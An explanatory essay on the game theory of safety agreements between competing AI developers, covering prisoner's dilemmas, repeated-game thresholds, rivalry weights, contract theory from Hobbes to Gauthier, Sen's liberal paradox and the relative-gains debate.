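# Stability of cooperative safety agreements among competing firms when relative standing matters

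## Safety agreements between rivals, and why relative standing might break them

In a cooperative safety agreement, competing firms each accept some cost or delay to make their products safer, on condition that their competitors do the same. The idea has become prominent in artificial intelligence, where the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Whether such an agreement holds depends on what each firm would gain by breaking it. That gain depends on whether the firm cares only about how well it does, or also about its relative standing, meaning its position compared with its rivals.

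### Two developers and six weeks of testing

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have each nearly finished a new model. Each could release it now or spend six more weeks testing it, and they have agreed to test. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 3, in whatever units they measure success. If only A skips testing, it reaches customers first and gets 5, while B gets 0. If both skip testing, neither gains a head start, both risk releasing a badly tested model, and each gets 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

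| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by its payoffs, which rank from best to worst as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Here, defecting means breaking the agreement to gain an advantage, by releasing instead of testing. If B tests, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This holds even if both promised to test, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs. Both firms release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing.

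Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe this problem in the AI industry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Each company has a reason to spend less on responsible development because doing so makes it faster, and the result can be less safety than the companies themselves would like. Much of the harm from a hasty release may fall on outsiders, and Qi, in the preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, finds that firms chasing a first-mover advantage release earlier than would be best for society. But harm to outsiders gives the firms no reason of their own to keep an agreement, so the table covers only the case in which both firms would judge themselves better off if both waited.

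### What repetition adds

A and B will presumably release more than one model, which means that B can respond to a breach. In the simplest arrangement, which game theorists call grim trigger, each developer tests until the other fails to, and then never tests again. If A breaches the agreement, it gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If A gives those later rounds enough weight, it does better by continuing to test. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest, without a court or regulator.

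In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash sent them comments and in them described the grim strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. He also pointed out that this strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone, provided that the game has no fixed end. If the players know which round is last, the threat of punishment no longer works. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start.

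A discount factor is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a party puts on the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. The critical discount factor, written δ*, is the lowest weight at which keeping the agreement is in the party's interest, so a higher δ* means a more fragile agreement. The discount factor reflects patience, but it can also reflect the chance that there will be a next round. A developer that expects one company to win outright within two years therefore has a low discount factor, however patient its managers are.

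Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because skipping testing is still each developer's best reply if it expects the other to skip forever. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that economists commonly take a higher δ* to mean that cooperation is less likely. That reading is sensible, but it does not follow from the threshold alone.

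### When a party minds its rival's gain

So far each developer has cared only about its own payoff. Now let it subtract something for each unit its rival gains. Call that amount the rivalry weight, α, so that a party's utility equals its own payoff minus α times the rival's payoff. The four outcomes, from best to worst, then look like this:

defect alone, 5; both keep the agreement, 3 − 3α; both defect, 1 − α; keep it alone, −5α.

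With α at one half, the values are 5, 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5. Their order hasn't changed, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one. A breach now gains a firm 3.5 instead of 2, and each later round of mutual defection loses it only 1 instead of 2. In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), Michael Taylor worked out the general case for players who want both a high payoff and "eminence", his term for the excess of their own payoff over the other player's. He proved that any such concern raises the temptation to defect, and that players must be more patient for conditional cooperation to hold. In *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, Matsumura and Matsushima (2012) similarly concluded that collusion between firms becomes less stable when relative performance enters the firms' objectives.

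At α = 1, mutual testing and mutual haste are both worth zero to each developer, so neither gains from an agreement to test. A negative α represents goodwill toward the rival. With the payoffs above, a developer that values each unit of its rival's payoff at more than two thirds of a unit of its own will test regardless of what the rival does.

A developer with a rivalry weight must know its rival's payoffs and measure them on the same scale as its own. Taylor concedes that this is a strong requirement. The plain prisoner's dilemma avoids it because each developer cares only about its own payoffs. The requirement is easier to meet for revenue or market share than for prestige.

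Sources also disagree about whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called their situation a classic case, since a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, disputes this for the decision whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, whoever builds alone either wins at the rival's expense or loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both sides. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, then once the chance of losing control passes 10%, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The game is then a stag hunt, in which cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, but each side needs to be confident that the other will cooperate.

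The post's model has no rivalry weight. Adding a weight α of one half raises the level of shared danger at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt from 10% to 25%, because a shared disaster hurts a firm less when its rival's loss partly compensates for its own. Caring about being ahead can therefore turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. For six weeks of testing on a single model, the shared danger is presumably well below either figure, so the prisoner's dilemma seems the better description.

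### Three reasons for wanting to lead

Companies may want to be ahead for quite different reasons, and the reasons often come mixed.

A firm's motive to lead is instrumental when it wants the lead for the profit, talent or power that will follow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes companies with multi-billion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and argues that fierce competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of responsible development. This motive alone is enough to produce a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about their own profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. These firms race when the risk from outrunning safety research is low.

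Positional concern is caring about relative standing for its own sake. Taylor's eminence-seekers have it, and so does any firm that would give up some profit to keep a competitor lower. The rivalry weight describes this motive most directly.

The remaining motive is distrust of whoever would lead instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes this motive from self-interest. A country might race because racing benefits it, but the claim that it *morally* should race depends on its victory being much better for the world. Developers reason similarly. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises the possibility that if only some developers hold back, the least cautious ones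 end up with the most powerful systems. Distrust can therefore lead even a public-spirited party to break an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

All three motives can lead a developer to skip the six weeks of testing, but they would lead A to respond differently if a competitor were about to overtake it and offered it an equal share of the resulting profits. If A wants to lead only for the money, it no longer needs to stay ahead. If A distrusts the competitor, the money doesn't address its concern, though A would willingly let a company it trusted go first. If A wants to be first for its own sake, neither the money nor the competitor's good character helps much.

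The remedy depends on the motive for winning. If the motive is instrumental, it makes sense to change the rewards of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a commitment by the winner to share its gains. Positional concern weakens some financial incentives but not others. A bonus of 1 paid to both developers for testing is worth only 1 − α to each, because each resents the other's bonus, whereas a fine of 1 on a developer that defects costs it the full 1. Limits that slow all developers without changing their order are another candidate, because no developer has to give up its place.

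A firm that distrusts a rival needs evidence about it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check that a company follows its stated safety practices. They could reassure a competitor that fears carelessness, but would do much less for one that fears how even a careful winner would use its power.

### What makes an agreement stable

An agreement is stable here if it meets three conditions, each of which can fail separately: rivals can reach it, they keep it, and it survives a change in who leads.

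Parties will reach an agreement only if each prefers it to no agreement by enough to cover the cost of negotiating and checking it. In the example, the joint gain from testing is 2 per developer when α is zero and 1 when α is one half, so rivalry reduces that margin even if no one cheats. The law may also hinder agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

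Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on how quickly rivals discover a breach. Taylor argued that cooperation requires more patience when rivals respond slowly, because a defector keeps its advantage for longer. Fudenberg and Koh derive the same effect for AI firms whose internal models stay hidden until deployment. For a middle range of risk, a joint slowdown holds only if the hidden period is short enough. Otherwise, by the time the rival reacts, the defector has a lead that the rival can't erase by racing.

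The simple repeated game can't represent a lasting lead, because every round starts level. Taylor thought this was perhaps the most important shortcoming of such models. A developer that skips testing today may still be ahead next year, and an agreement that suited two equals may not suit a leader and a follower. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses until the follower catches up, and then both firms advance at the pace of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. The firms in this model care only about profit. A leader that also cared about relative standing would dislike losing its lead, so it would probably be less willing to pause. Followers can be a problem too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) link unsafe choices to being behind.

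### What each kind of evidence can show

Social choice and contract theory can establish which agreements people with given preferences would all accept. Repeated-game models give exact thresholds for when parties will keep an agreement, but they usually assume fixed payoffs. Models of AI races allow leads, risks and information to change over time, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that their relevance to real development depends on their assumptions.

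In laboratory experiments, researchers observe people's choices instead of assuming their preferences. Fernández Domingos and Han had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and tested whether the level of private risk affected their choices. This design can show how individuals respond to risk and to falling behind, but it is much weaker evidence of how a board of directors would act with billions of dollars at stake.

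Evidence from other industries involves real firms and real money, but those firms seldom face a danger that could end the whole market, and the record omits undiscovered secret agreements. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but it is the hardest to interpret when it comes to motive, because a company that releases a model early may want profit, want to be first, or fear being overtaken.

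## Social choice and contract theory: agreements among people who care how others fare

The worry that rivalry undermines agreements is much older than game theory. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people with no government over them quarrel for three main reasons. Competition leads them to attack for gain, diffidence (by which he means distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. These correspond fairly closely to a firm's instrumental motive for wanting to lead, its distrust of rivals and its positional concern.

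Glory is the motive that makes it hard to base cooperation on agreement. Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why people can't live together without a government, as bees and ants do. Part of his answer is that a bee's private good is the same as the common good, whereas people enjoy comparing themselves with others and "can relish nothing but what is eminent". Taylor's eminence-seekers take their name from this passage. In *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that no large or lasting society can begin from the desire for glory, because glory consists in comparison and nobody has it if everyone does.

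A contract based on self-interest works by making each party better off than it would be without the contract. Such a contract can give everyone more food, money or safety, but it can't give everyone more eminence at once. Hobbes thought that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so his solution relies on fear of death and on a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. It doesn't try to satisfy the desire for glory.

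Scholars disagree about how comparative Hobbes meant glory to be. *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* argues that *Leviathan* moves away from the traditional idea of glory as intrinsically comparative, and that people fight because they take disagreement as a sign of contempt. That reading leaves more room for agreement, because rivals can all show one another respect even though only one can come first. But it is hard to reconcile with the remark about eminence, which is also in *Leviathan*.

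Strict competition can also arise without any desire for glory. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that violence in *Leviathan* begins when two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, and that this drives moderate people to fight as well as those who enjoy domination. Two firms in a market that only one can win are in a similar position, even if neither cares about rank.

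### Leaving rivalry out of the bargain

Luban describes thinkers who hoped to replace pride, the drive for superiority over others, with self-interest, the desire for more of some material good. This change seemed to offer an escape from zero-sum struggles over rank. Twentieth-century contract theorists made much the same substitution in their assumptions.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from the bargain that rational people would strike. His bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. He called their preferences "non-tuistic", a term he took from the economist Philip Wicksteed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gauthier wanted to show that being moral is rational even for someone with no concern for others, so he couldn't assume such concern.

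Gauthier had other reasons too. People who care about others may accept worse terms for their sake, and Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes Gauthier's hope that justice would keep sociability from becoming a basis for exploitation. Gauthier also worried about double-counting, because if one bargainer wants another to do well, the second person's wishes seem to enter the bargain twice.

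John Rawls made a similar assumption in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy. They want as much as possible for themselves in absolute terms, and they feel no envy. An envious person, in Rawls's sense, would give up something of their own so that others had less. Rawls thought that envy tends to make everyone worse off and that the choice of principles shouldn't depend on it. He then asks whether a society that followed the chosen principles would provoke enough envy to undermine itself, and argues that it would not.

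Critics of Gauthier replied that real bargainers care how others fare. Dimock (1999) reports in *Defending Non-Tuism* that Peter Vallentyne, Morris and Donald Hubin each examined the defences of Gauthier's assumption and concluded that all of them fail. Vallentyne objected that a theory that grounds morality in rationality alone should not set aside desires that rational people may have. Hubin (1991) adds in *Non-tuism* that Gauthier also wants to show that keeping the bargain is rational, but terms that suit people without rivalry may give a resentful person no reason to comply. Hubin also warns that, without the assumption, people may strike mutually beneficial bargains in far fewer cases. Gauthier partly conceded in 1988, when he tentatively proposed a less central role for the assumption.

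Dimock defends a narrower version. She argues that people would do better to keep their concern for one another out of the bargaining, though she doesn't want them to stop caring. Suppose A, B and C are dividing the gains from a joint project, and C enjoys seeing B do well. A might demand a larger share to match C's extra enjoyment, but B and C have no reason to grant it, because they would do better to leave A out. Dimock accepts another philosopher's objection to the double-counting argument, which is that if C's affection raises B's share, rational bargaining must raise A's share to match, so A has nothing to complain about.

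Similar reasoning could apply to resentment. If A's dislike of B's success counted in the bargain, B would have to compensate A for B's own gains, and B might reasonably refuse. That is a good argument about what terms are fair, but it does less to show that A will keep them. A theorist of justice can ask what people would accept if they set rivalry aside, but a safety agreement has to work with the motives its parties actually have. For present purposes, then, Hubin seems to be right.

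An agreement could also exclude rivalrous parties. Gregory Kavka imagined an "Inequality Glutton", who wants to have more than others, as a problem for Gauthier's theory. Morris suspects that other people would not find it worthwhile to admit such gluttons to their cooperative ventures until the gluttons gave up those preferences. Exclusion may work for a business partnership, but it works badly for a safety agreement, because a developer outside the agreement goes on building AI and may be the one the members most need to slow down.

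### When no agreement can help both

The threat that Hobbes saw in glory has an exact limiting case. Let a and b be the payoffs of two parties, A and B, and let each have a rivalry weight of 1, so that each subtracts the whole of its rival's payoff from its own:

A's utility = a − b

B's utility = b − a

A's utility is a − b, and B's is b − a, the negative of A's. If an agreement changes the payoffs from a and b to a′ and b′, and A prefers the result, then a′ − b′ is greater than a − b. It follows that b′ − a′ is less than b − a, so B loses as much utility as A gains. No agreement can therefore make both better off.

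Side payments don't help. If A pays B one unit, A's utility falls by 2 and B's rises by 2, which only moves the loss from one party to the other. A shared danger doesn't give them a reason to cooperate either. A disaster that takes 100 units from each leaves the difference between them unchanged, so neither would pay anything to prevent it. It is hard to believe that any company is quite like this, since its managers would presumably want to avoid the disaster for their own sake.

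The proof holds only if both parties have a weight of 1. If A has a weight of 1 and B cares only about its own payoff, they can still agree, provided both payoffs rise and A's rises more. The proof also covers only two parties. If there are three firms, and each firm's utility is its own payoff minus the average of its rivals' payoffs, the three utilities add to zero. No agreement can then benefit all three, but two can still gain by combining against the third.

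A desire for rank does not always rule out agreement. Hubin makes this point against Jan Narveson, who seemed to think that bargaining requires the parties to have no positional desires. People with positional desires may have other desires too, and they may want to be ahead in different things. Hubin's example is two people who each want both a larger income and more advanced degrees than the other. If one cares more about the income and the other about the degrees, they can make a deal. Similarly, a developer that wants the most capable model and a developer that wants the most customers might agree on terms that would be impossible if both wanted to lead in the same thing. When competition is total, Hubin thinks a contract theorist should accept that no moral restrictions apply between the parties.

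### The Prude and the Lewd

Preferences about other people can also create room for an agreement, as an example from social choice theory shows. Social choice theorists study how a group might turn its members' preferences into a single ranking. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict between two principles that such a ranking might follow. Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. The second principle is a minimal form of liberty, which requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes. Sen's illustrations are the colour of your own walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most people would like you to choose differently.

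There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, the Prude and the Lewd. The possible outcomes are that the Prude reads it (a), the Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

The Prude would most like nobody to read the book (c). If someone must read it, he would rather read it himself (a) than expose the Lewd to it (b), so his order is c, a, b. The Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for the Prude to read it, so his order is a, b, c. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a summary in which the Lewd's desire to corrupt the Prude is stronger than his desire to enjoy his own corruption.

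Under the liberty principle, the Prude decides between reading the book himself (a) and nobody reading it (c). He prefers that nobody read it, so society ranks c above a. The Lewd likewise decides between reading it himself (b) and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it, so society ranks b above c. But both men prefer a to b, so the Pareto principle puts a above b. As Econlib sets out, the social preference now runs in a circle, from c to a to b and back to c, so whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

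Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, read such cycles as a sign that people's choices seriously harm others. One of their solutions gives people the final say only where their choices don't cause such harm. The example fits this reading, because the Prude moves the Lewd from his best outcome to his worst by picking c over a, and the Lewd does the same to the Prude by picking b over c.

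The conflict becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each man has his own copy and cares more about whether the other reads the book than whether he reads it himself. The table scores each outcome from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with the Prude's score first.

| | Lewd abstains | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Prude abstains** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prude does better by not reading the book, whatever the Lewd does, and the Lewd does better by reading it, whatever the Prude does. Each therefore gets 1, though each would get 2 if the Prude read it and the Lewd did not. The obvious solution seems to be a contract in which the Prude promises to read the book and the Lewd promises not to. Neither gives up his rights objectionably, since people waive rights by contract all the time.

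Sen was not persuaded, because the contract leaves the incentives unchanged. The Prude still has a reason to turn the pages without reading them, and the Lewd to get hold of the book in secret. Somebody would have to watch both men at home, and Sen thought such policing would be a worse threat to liberty than the problem it was meant to solve. He also doubted that the two would, or should, want such a contract, since people who value liberty might prefer to mind their own business even when they care what others read.

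In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), Allan Gibbard had proposed solving the problem by making rights conditional on where their use would lead. The Prude has a right to choose *c* over *a*. But if he uses it, the Lewd can use his own right to move from *c* to *b*, which the Prude likes less than *a*. A Prude who foresees this would waive his right, and society can then choose *a*, which respects both principles as Gibbard understands rights. Gibbard does not explain what would get the Prude to read the book once the Lewd has agreed to leave it alone.

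Brian Barry argued in *Lady Chatterley's Lover and Doctor Fischer's Bomb Party* (1986) that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. Barry held that liberal rights determine who may decide and do not rank the outcomes. The Prude and the Lewd are free to trade or not. If they can't trust each other enough to trade, they miss a benefit, but nobody has violated a liberal principle. Barry seems right about what rights are for, but he concedes that the two may not be able to reach the better outcome.

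Sen's point about enforcement applies less strongly to AI companies, because an inspector at a laboratory does not intrude on private life as one in the Prude's sitting room would. Inspection still takes effort and risks exposing trade secrets. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan argues that enforcing a contract is always a burden, because each party would do best by breaking the rules while the others kept them. He applies this to everyone, including people who look unlikely to cheat.

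### From a dilemma to an assurance game

Sen had already met the same difficulty in his 1960s work on how much a society should save for future generations. Someone may be unwilling to save an extra pound for them, whatever other people do, yet prefer everyone saving a pound to nobody saving one. Sen called this the isolation paradox. It has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, so voluntary promises are not enough and the agreement to save must be enforced. He contrasted it with what he called the assurance game, a kind of stag hunt in which each person would save if the others did, so no enforcement is needed.

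Concern for others can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it does not always do so. In the earlier example, two developers each get 3 if both test their models and 1 if both skip testing, while a developer that skips testing when its rival tests gets 5 and leaves the rival with 0. Suppose each now values a unit of its rival's payoff at half a unit of its own. Mutual testing is then worth 4.5 to each, but skipping while the rival tests is still worth 5, so a developer that expects its rival to test would still skip. A developer that expects its rival to skip would now test, since testing is worth 2.5 to it and skipping only 1.5. Each wants to do the opposite of what it expects the other to do, so this is not an assurance game, in which each would want to do the same as the other.

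If the payoff from releasing alone falls to 3.5 and each developer values its rival's payoff at 0.3, mutual testing is worth 3.9 and releasing alone 3.5, while mutual release is worth 1.3 and testing alone 1.05. Each developer then does best to match the other's choice, which makes this an assurance game. With this simple kind of goodwill, an assurance game can arise only if the gain from breaking the agreement alone is smaller than the loss from keeping it alone. This suggests that moderate goodwill may not be enough without measures that reduce the head start from a breach.

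In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), Sen suggested that people need not actually have these preferences, as long as they act as if they did. If both developers act as though they ranked mutual testing first, and each expects the other to do so, they get 3 each instead of 1, which is better even by their own selfish standard. But a selfish developer would do better still by releasing while its rival behaves this way. Gauthier tried to solve this problem. As Hubin explains, he counts an action as rational if it follows from a disposition that would serve the agent best. A disposition to cooperate with other cooperators may pass that test, but only if others can recognise it well enough to reward it. A company's stated commitment to safety is weak evidence of such a disposition, because a company that planned to cheat would make the same statement.

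Uncertainty about other people's motives can also undermine cooperation in an assurance game. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) models Hobbes's argument using a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Some players, called dominators, enjoy being ahead. The others, called "modest", dislike a gap in either direction, which economists call inequity aversion. A modest player's utility is their own payoff minus a modesty weight times the gap. Defecting alone earns $3 but opens a gap of $3, so a player with a weight of at least one third gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. If both players are known to be this modest, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

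In the full model, players cannot see each other's weights. A player whose weight is exactly one third will cooperate only if certain that the other player will, while a player with a weight of 1 needs a probability of at least two thirds. If weights are spread evenly between one third and 1, everyone can cooperate. But if the spread extends slightly lower, so that 1% of players always defect, the players just above one third can no longer be certain of cooperation. They defect too, which brings the total to about 2%. The players just above them then defect, bringing it to about 3%, and this continues until nobody cooperates. This can happen even though almost all of these players would have preferred mutual cooperation, and even if none of them enjoys being ahead.

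The collapse depends on how the weights are distributed. When they are evenly spread, there is always someone who was barely modest enough to cooperate and now stops. If everyone outside the defecting 1% had a modesty weight of 0.6 or more, each would need only a 78% chance that the other player would cooperate, and the agreement could survive.

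## Repeated games: how much rivalry an agreement can bear

Suppose each of two firms subtracts α times its rival's payoff from its own. A firm accepts an agreement only if its own gain, compared with having no agreement, exceeds α times its rival's gain. It then keeps the agreement only if its later losses from a breach would exceed its immediate gain. A higher α makes both conditions harder to meet. If α is 1 for both firms, no agreement can leave both better off by this measure. Most firms presumably have an α well below 1, so rivalry makes agreement harder for them without necessarily ruling it out.

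### Getting a rival to accept

Suppose firms A and B both have a rivalry weight of 0.5, and an agreement would bring A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 4. A's utility would rise by 10 − (0.5 × 4) = 8. B's would change by 4 − (0.5 × 10) = −1, so B refuses, even though it would gain 4. If A pays B 1, the gains become 9 and 5. B's utility then rises by 0.5 and A's by 6.5, so both accept. The payment of 1 adds 1.5 to B's utility because it raises B's gain by 1 and lowers A's by 1.

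In general, a firm with weight α needs at least a share α/(1 + α) of the joint gain. With a weight of 0.5 that is one third, or 4.67 out of 14, so B was only 0.67 short. With a weight of 0.9 each firm needs 47%, so only a nearly equal split satisfies both. If the two weights differ, some division still satisfies both firms as long as the product of their weights is below 1. For example, a firm with a weight of 1.5 could reach an agreement with a firm whose weight is 0.5, but it would need at least 60% of the gain.

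Rivalry below this limit doesn't rule out an agreement, provided the parties can divide the gains as they like. That condition is hard to meet in a safety agreement. Much of the gain is a lower chance of disaster, which one developer can't transfer to another, and a company that paid its competitor to accept a delay would probably draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The firms might have to divide the gains through uneven terms instead, such as a longer testing period for one than for the other.

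### The dispute over relative gains

Political scientists debated much the same condition in the 1980s and 1990s, with states in place of firms. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco criticised scholars who thought international institutions could help states cooperate without a world government. He argued that states in that position have to worry about one another's power, so a state will turn down an agreement that benefits it if its partners would benefit more. He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap.

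Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula doesn't fit the claim. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, so it accepts a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. The rivalry weight α equals k/(1 + k), so a k of 0.7 gives an α of 0.41. A state would refuse every deal in which its partner gained more only if α were 1, which no finite k can produce. Lieshout took this mismatch as a fault in the formula, but the formula seems more realistic than the claim. Lieshout also pointed out that a state facing certain destruction will join an alliance that saves it, however much more its ally gains.

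Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced concern about relative gains to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement over relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's account, a state that cares only about its own welfare can still mind a partner's larger gain, because the partner might use that gain against it later. This instrumental motive would disappear if the partner could no longer exploit its advantage.

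Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, set out two conditions that must both hold for relative gains to block an agreement of this kind. The parties must be unable to promise that they won't use their gains to extract more later, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the current balance of power. The second condition holds only if no remedy like A's payment to B is available. Fearon complained that Grieco's side had never explained why states couldn't adjust the terms. Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect bargaining to remove the problem routinely. Fearon himself suggests a better answer, that very cautious states might prefer no agreement to any division of the gains if they can't predict who will benefit. AI developers could easily be in that position, since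 it is hard to predict which of them a six-month slowdown would favour.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect is much weaker among more than two. This can happen when each firm subtracts half of its rivals' average payoff from its own. Suppose two firms sign an agreement that brings each of them 10. If they are the only two firms, the agreement is worth 5 to each. If there are five firms, only one of each signatory's four rivals gains, so the rivals' average payoff rises by 2.5 and the agreement is worth 8.75 to each signatory.

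However, if all five firms sign and each gains 10, the rivals' average also rises by 10, and the agreement is again worth only 5. Having more firms therefore does not help a safety agreement that must include every leading developer. Taylor reached a compatible result for players who care about their average lead over everyone else. If defectors do better the more others cooperate, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, as long as each player gives some weight to its own payoff. He also found that a subgroup can sometimes sustain cooperation by itself, but every player would rather be outside it. Each then has a reason to commit early to staying out.

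In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states didn't depend on the disputed assumptions.

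*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects that the two sides drew the wrong contrast, because any division of a good is relative and any benefits that follow are separate. The post's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed doesn't change that. Similarly, an agreement that holds developers at their current positions confirms somebody's lead, however much safety it brings to everyone.

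### Why patience can delay an agreement

Patience helps parties keep an agreement, but Fearon argued that it can make one harder to reach. The longer the parties expect the terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

In his model, two parties prefer different versions of an agreement, and each holds out until one gives in. Suppose a party's preferred version is worth 6 a year to it, the other version 4, and no agreement 1. A party that holds out loses 3 a year compared with accepting the worse version, but gains an extra 2 a year from the time the other gives in. In equilibrium, each party gives in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting a little longer. That rate is the annual discount rate times the yearly loss from waiting, divided by the yearly difference in value between the two versions. The standoff lasts 3.3 years on average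 with a discount rate of 10%, and 6.7 years if the parties are more patient and the rate is 5%.

Rivalry prolongs the standoff further. With a discount rate of 10% and a rivalry weight of 0.25, the difference between the versions grows from 2 to 2.5, because each party also cares about how much the other gets. The loss from waiting falls from 3 to 1.75, because the other party's losses partly make up for each party's own. The average delay is about seven years. These figures depend on there being only two versions and no side payments, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

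When several parties negotiate, one that holds out risks being excluded from a deal among the others. Fearon notes that this risk gives it a reason to settle sooner, but only if the others don't need it. The developer closest to the most capable model would have little reason to worry about exclusion, since an agreement without it would achieve much less.

### When a breach pays

Return to the two developers who agreed to test their models. Call a developer's payoff T if it alone skips testing, R if both test, P if both skip, and S if it tests alone. In the example these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a breach leads both to skip testing forever, and each values the next round at δ times the current one, then keeping the agreement is worth

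R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Rearranging gives the critical discount factor:

δ* = (T − R) / (T − P).

With the example's payoffs, δ* = 2/4 = 0.5.

With a rivalry weight of α, T stays at 5, R becomes 3 − 3α and P becomes 1 − α, so

δ* = (2 + 3α) / (4 + α).

The threshold is 0.65 at α = 0.25, 0.78 at α = 0.5, and 1 at α = 1, where no amount of patience makes keeping the agreement strictly better.

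Solving the formula for α shows that the agreement can bear a rivalry weight of at most (4δ − 2) / (3 − δ). This limit is 0.76 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, 0.44 when δ is 0.75, and 0.17 when δ is 0.6. A developer might have a discount factor of 0.75 because it sees a one in four chance, each round, that the contest will end before the next. If the two developers' weights differ, the more rivalrous developer determines whether the agreement holds, since both must find it worth keeping.

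The original formula leaves out S, the payoff to a developer that tests alone, because a selfish cheat doesn't care how badly its victim does. S matters when the cheat is rivalrous. If S falls from 0 to −2, the threshold stays at 0.5 for selfish developers but rises from 0.78 to 0.82 for those with a rivalry weight of 0.5. Protecting the firm that keeps its word is therefore not only fairer but also makes cheating less attractive to a rivalrous competitor.

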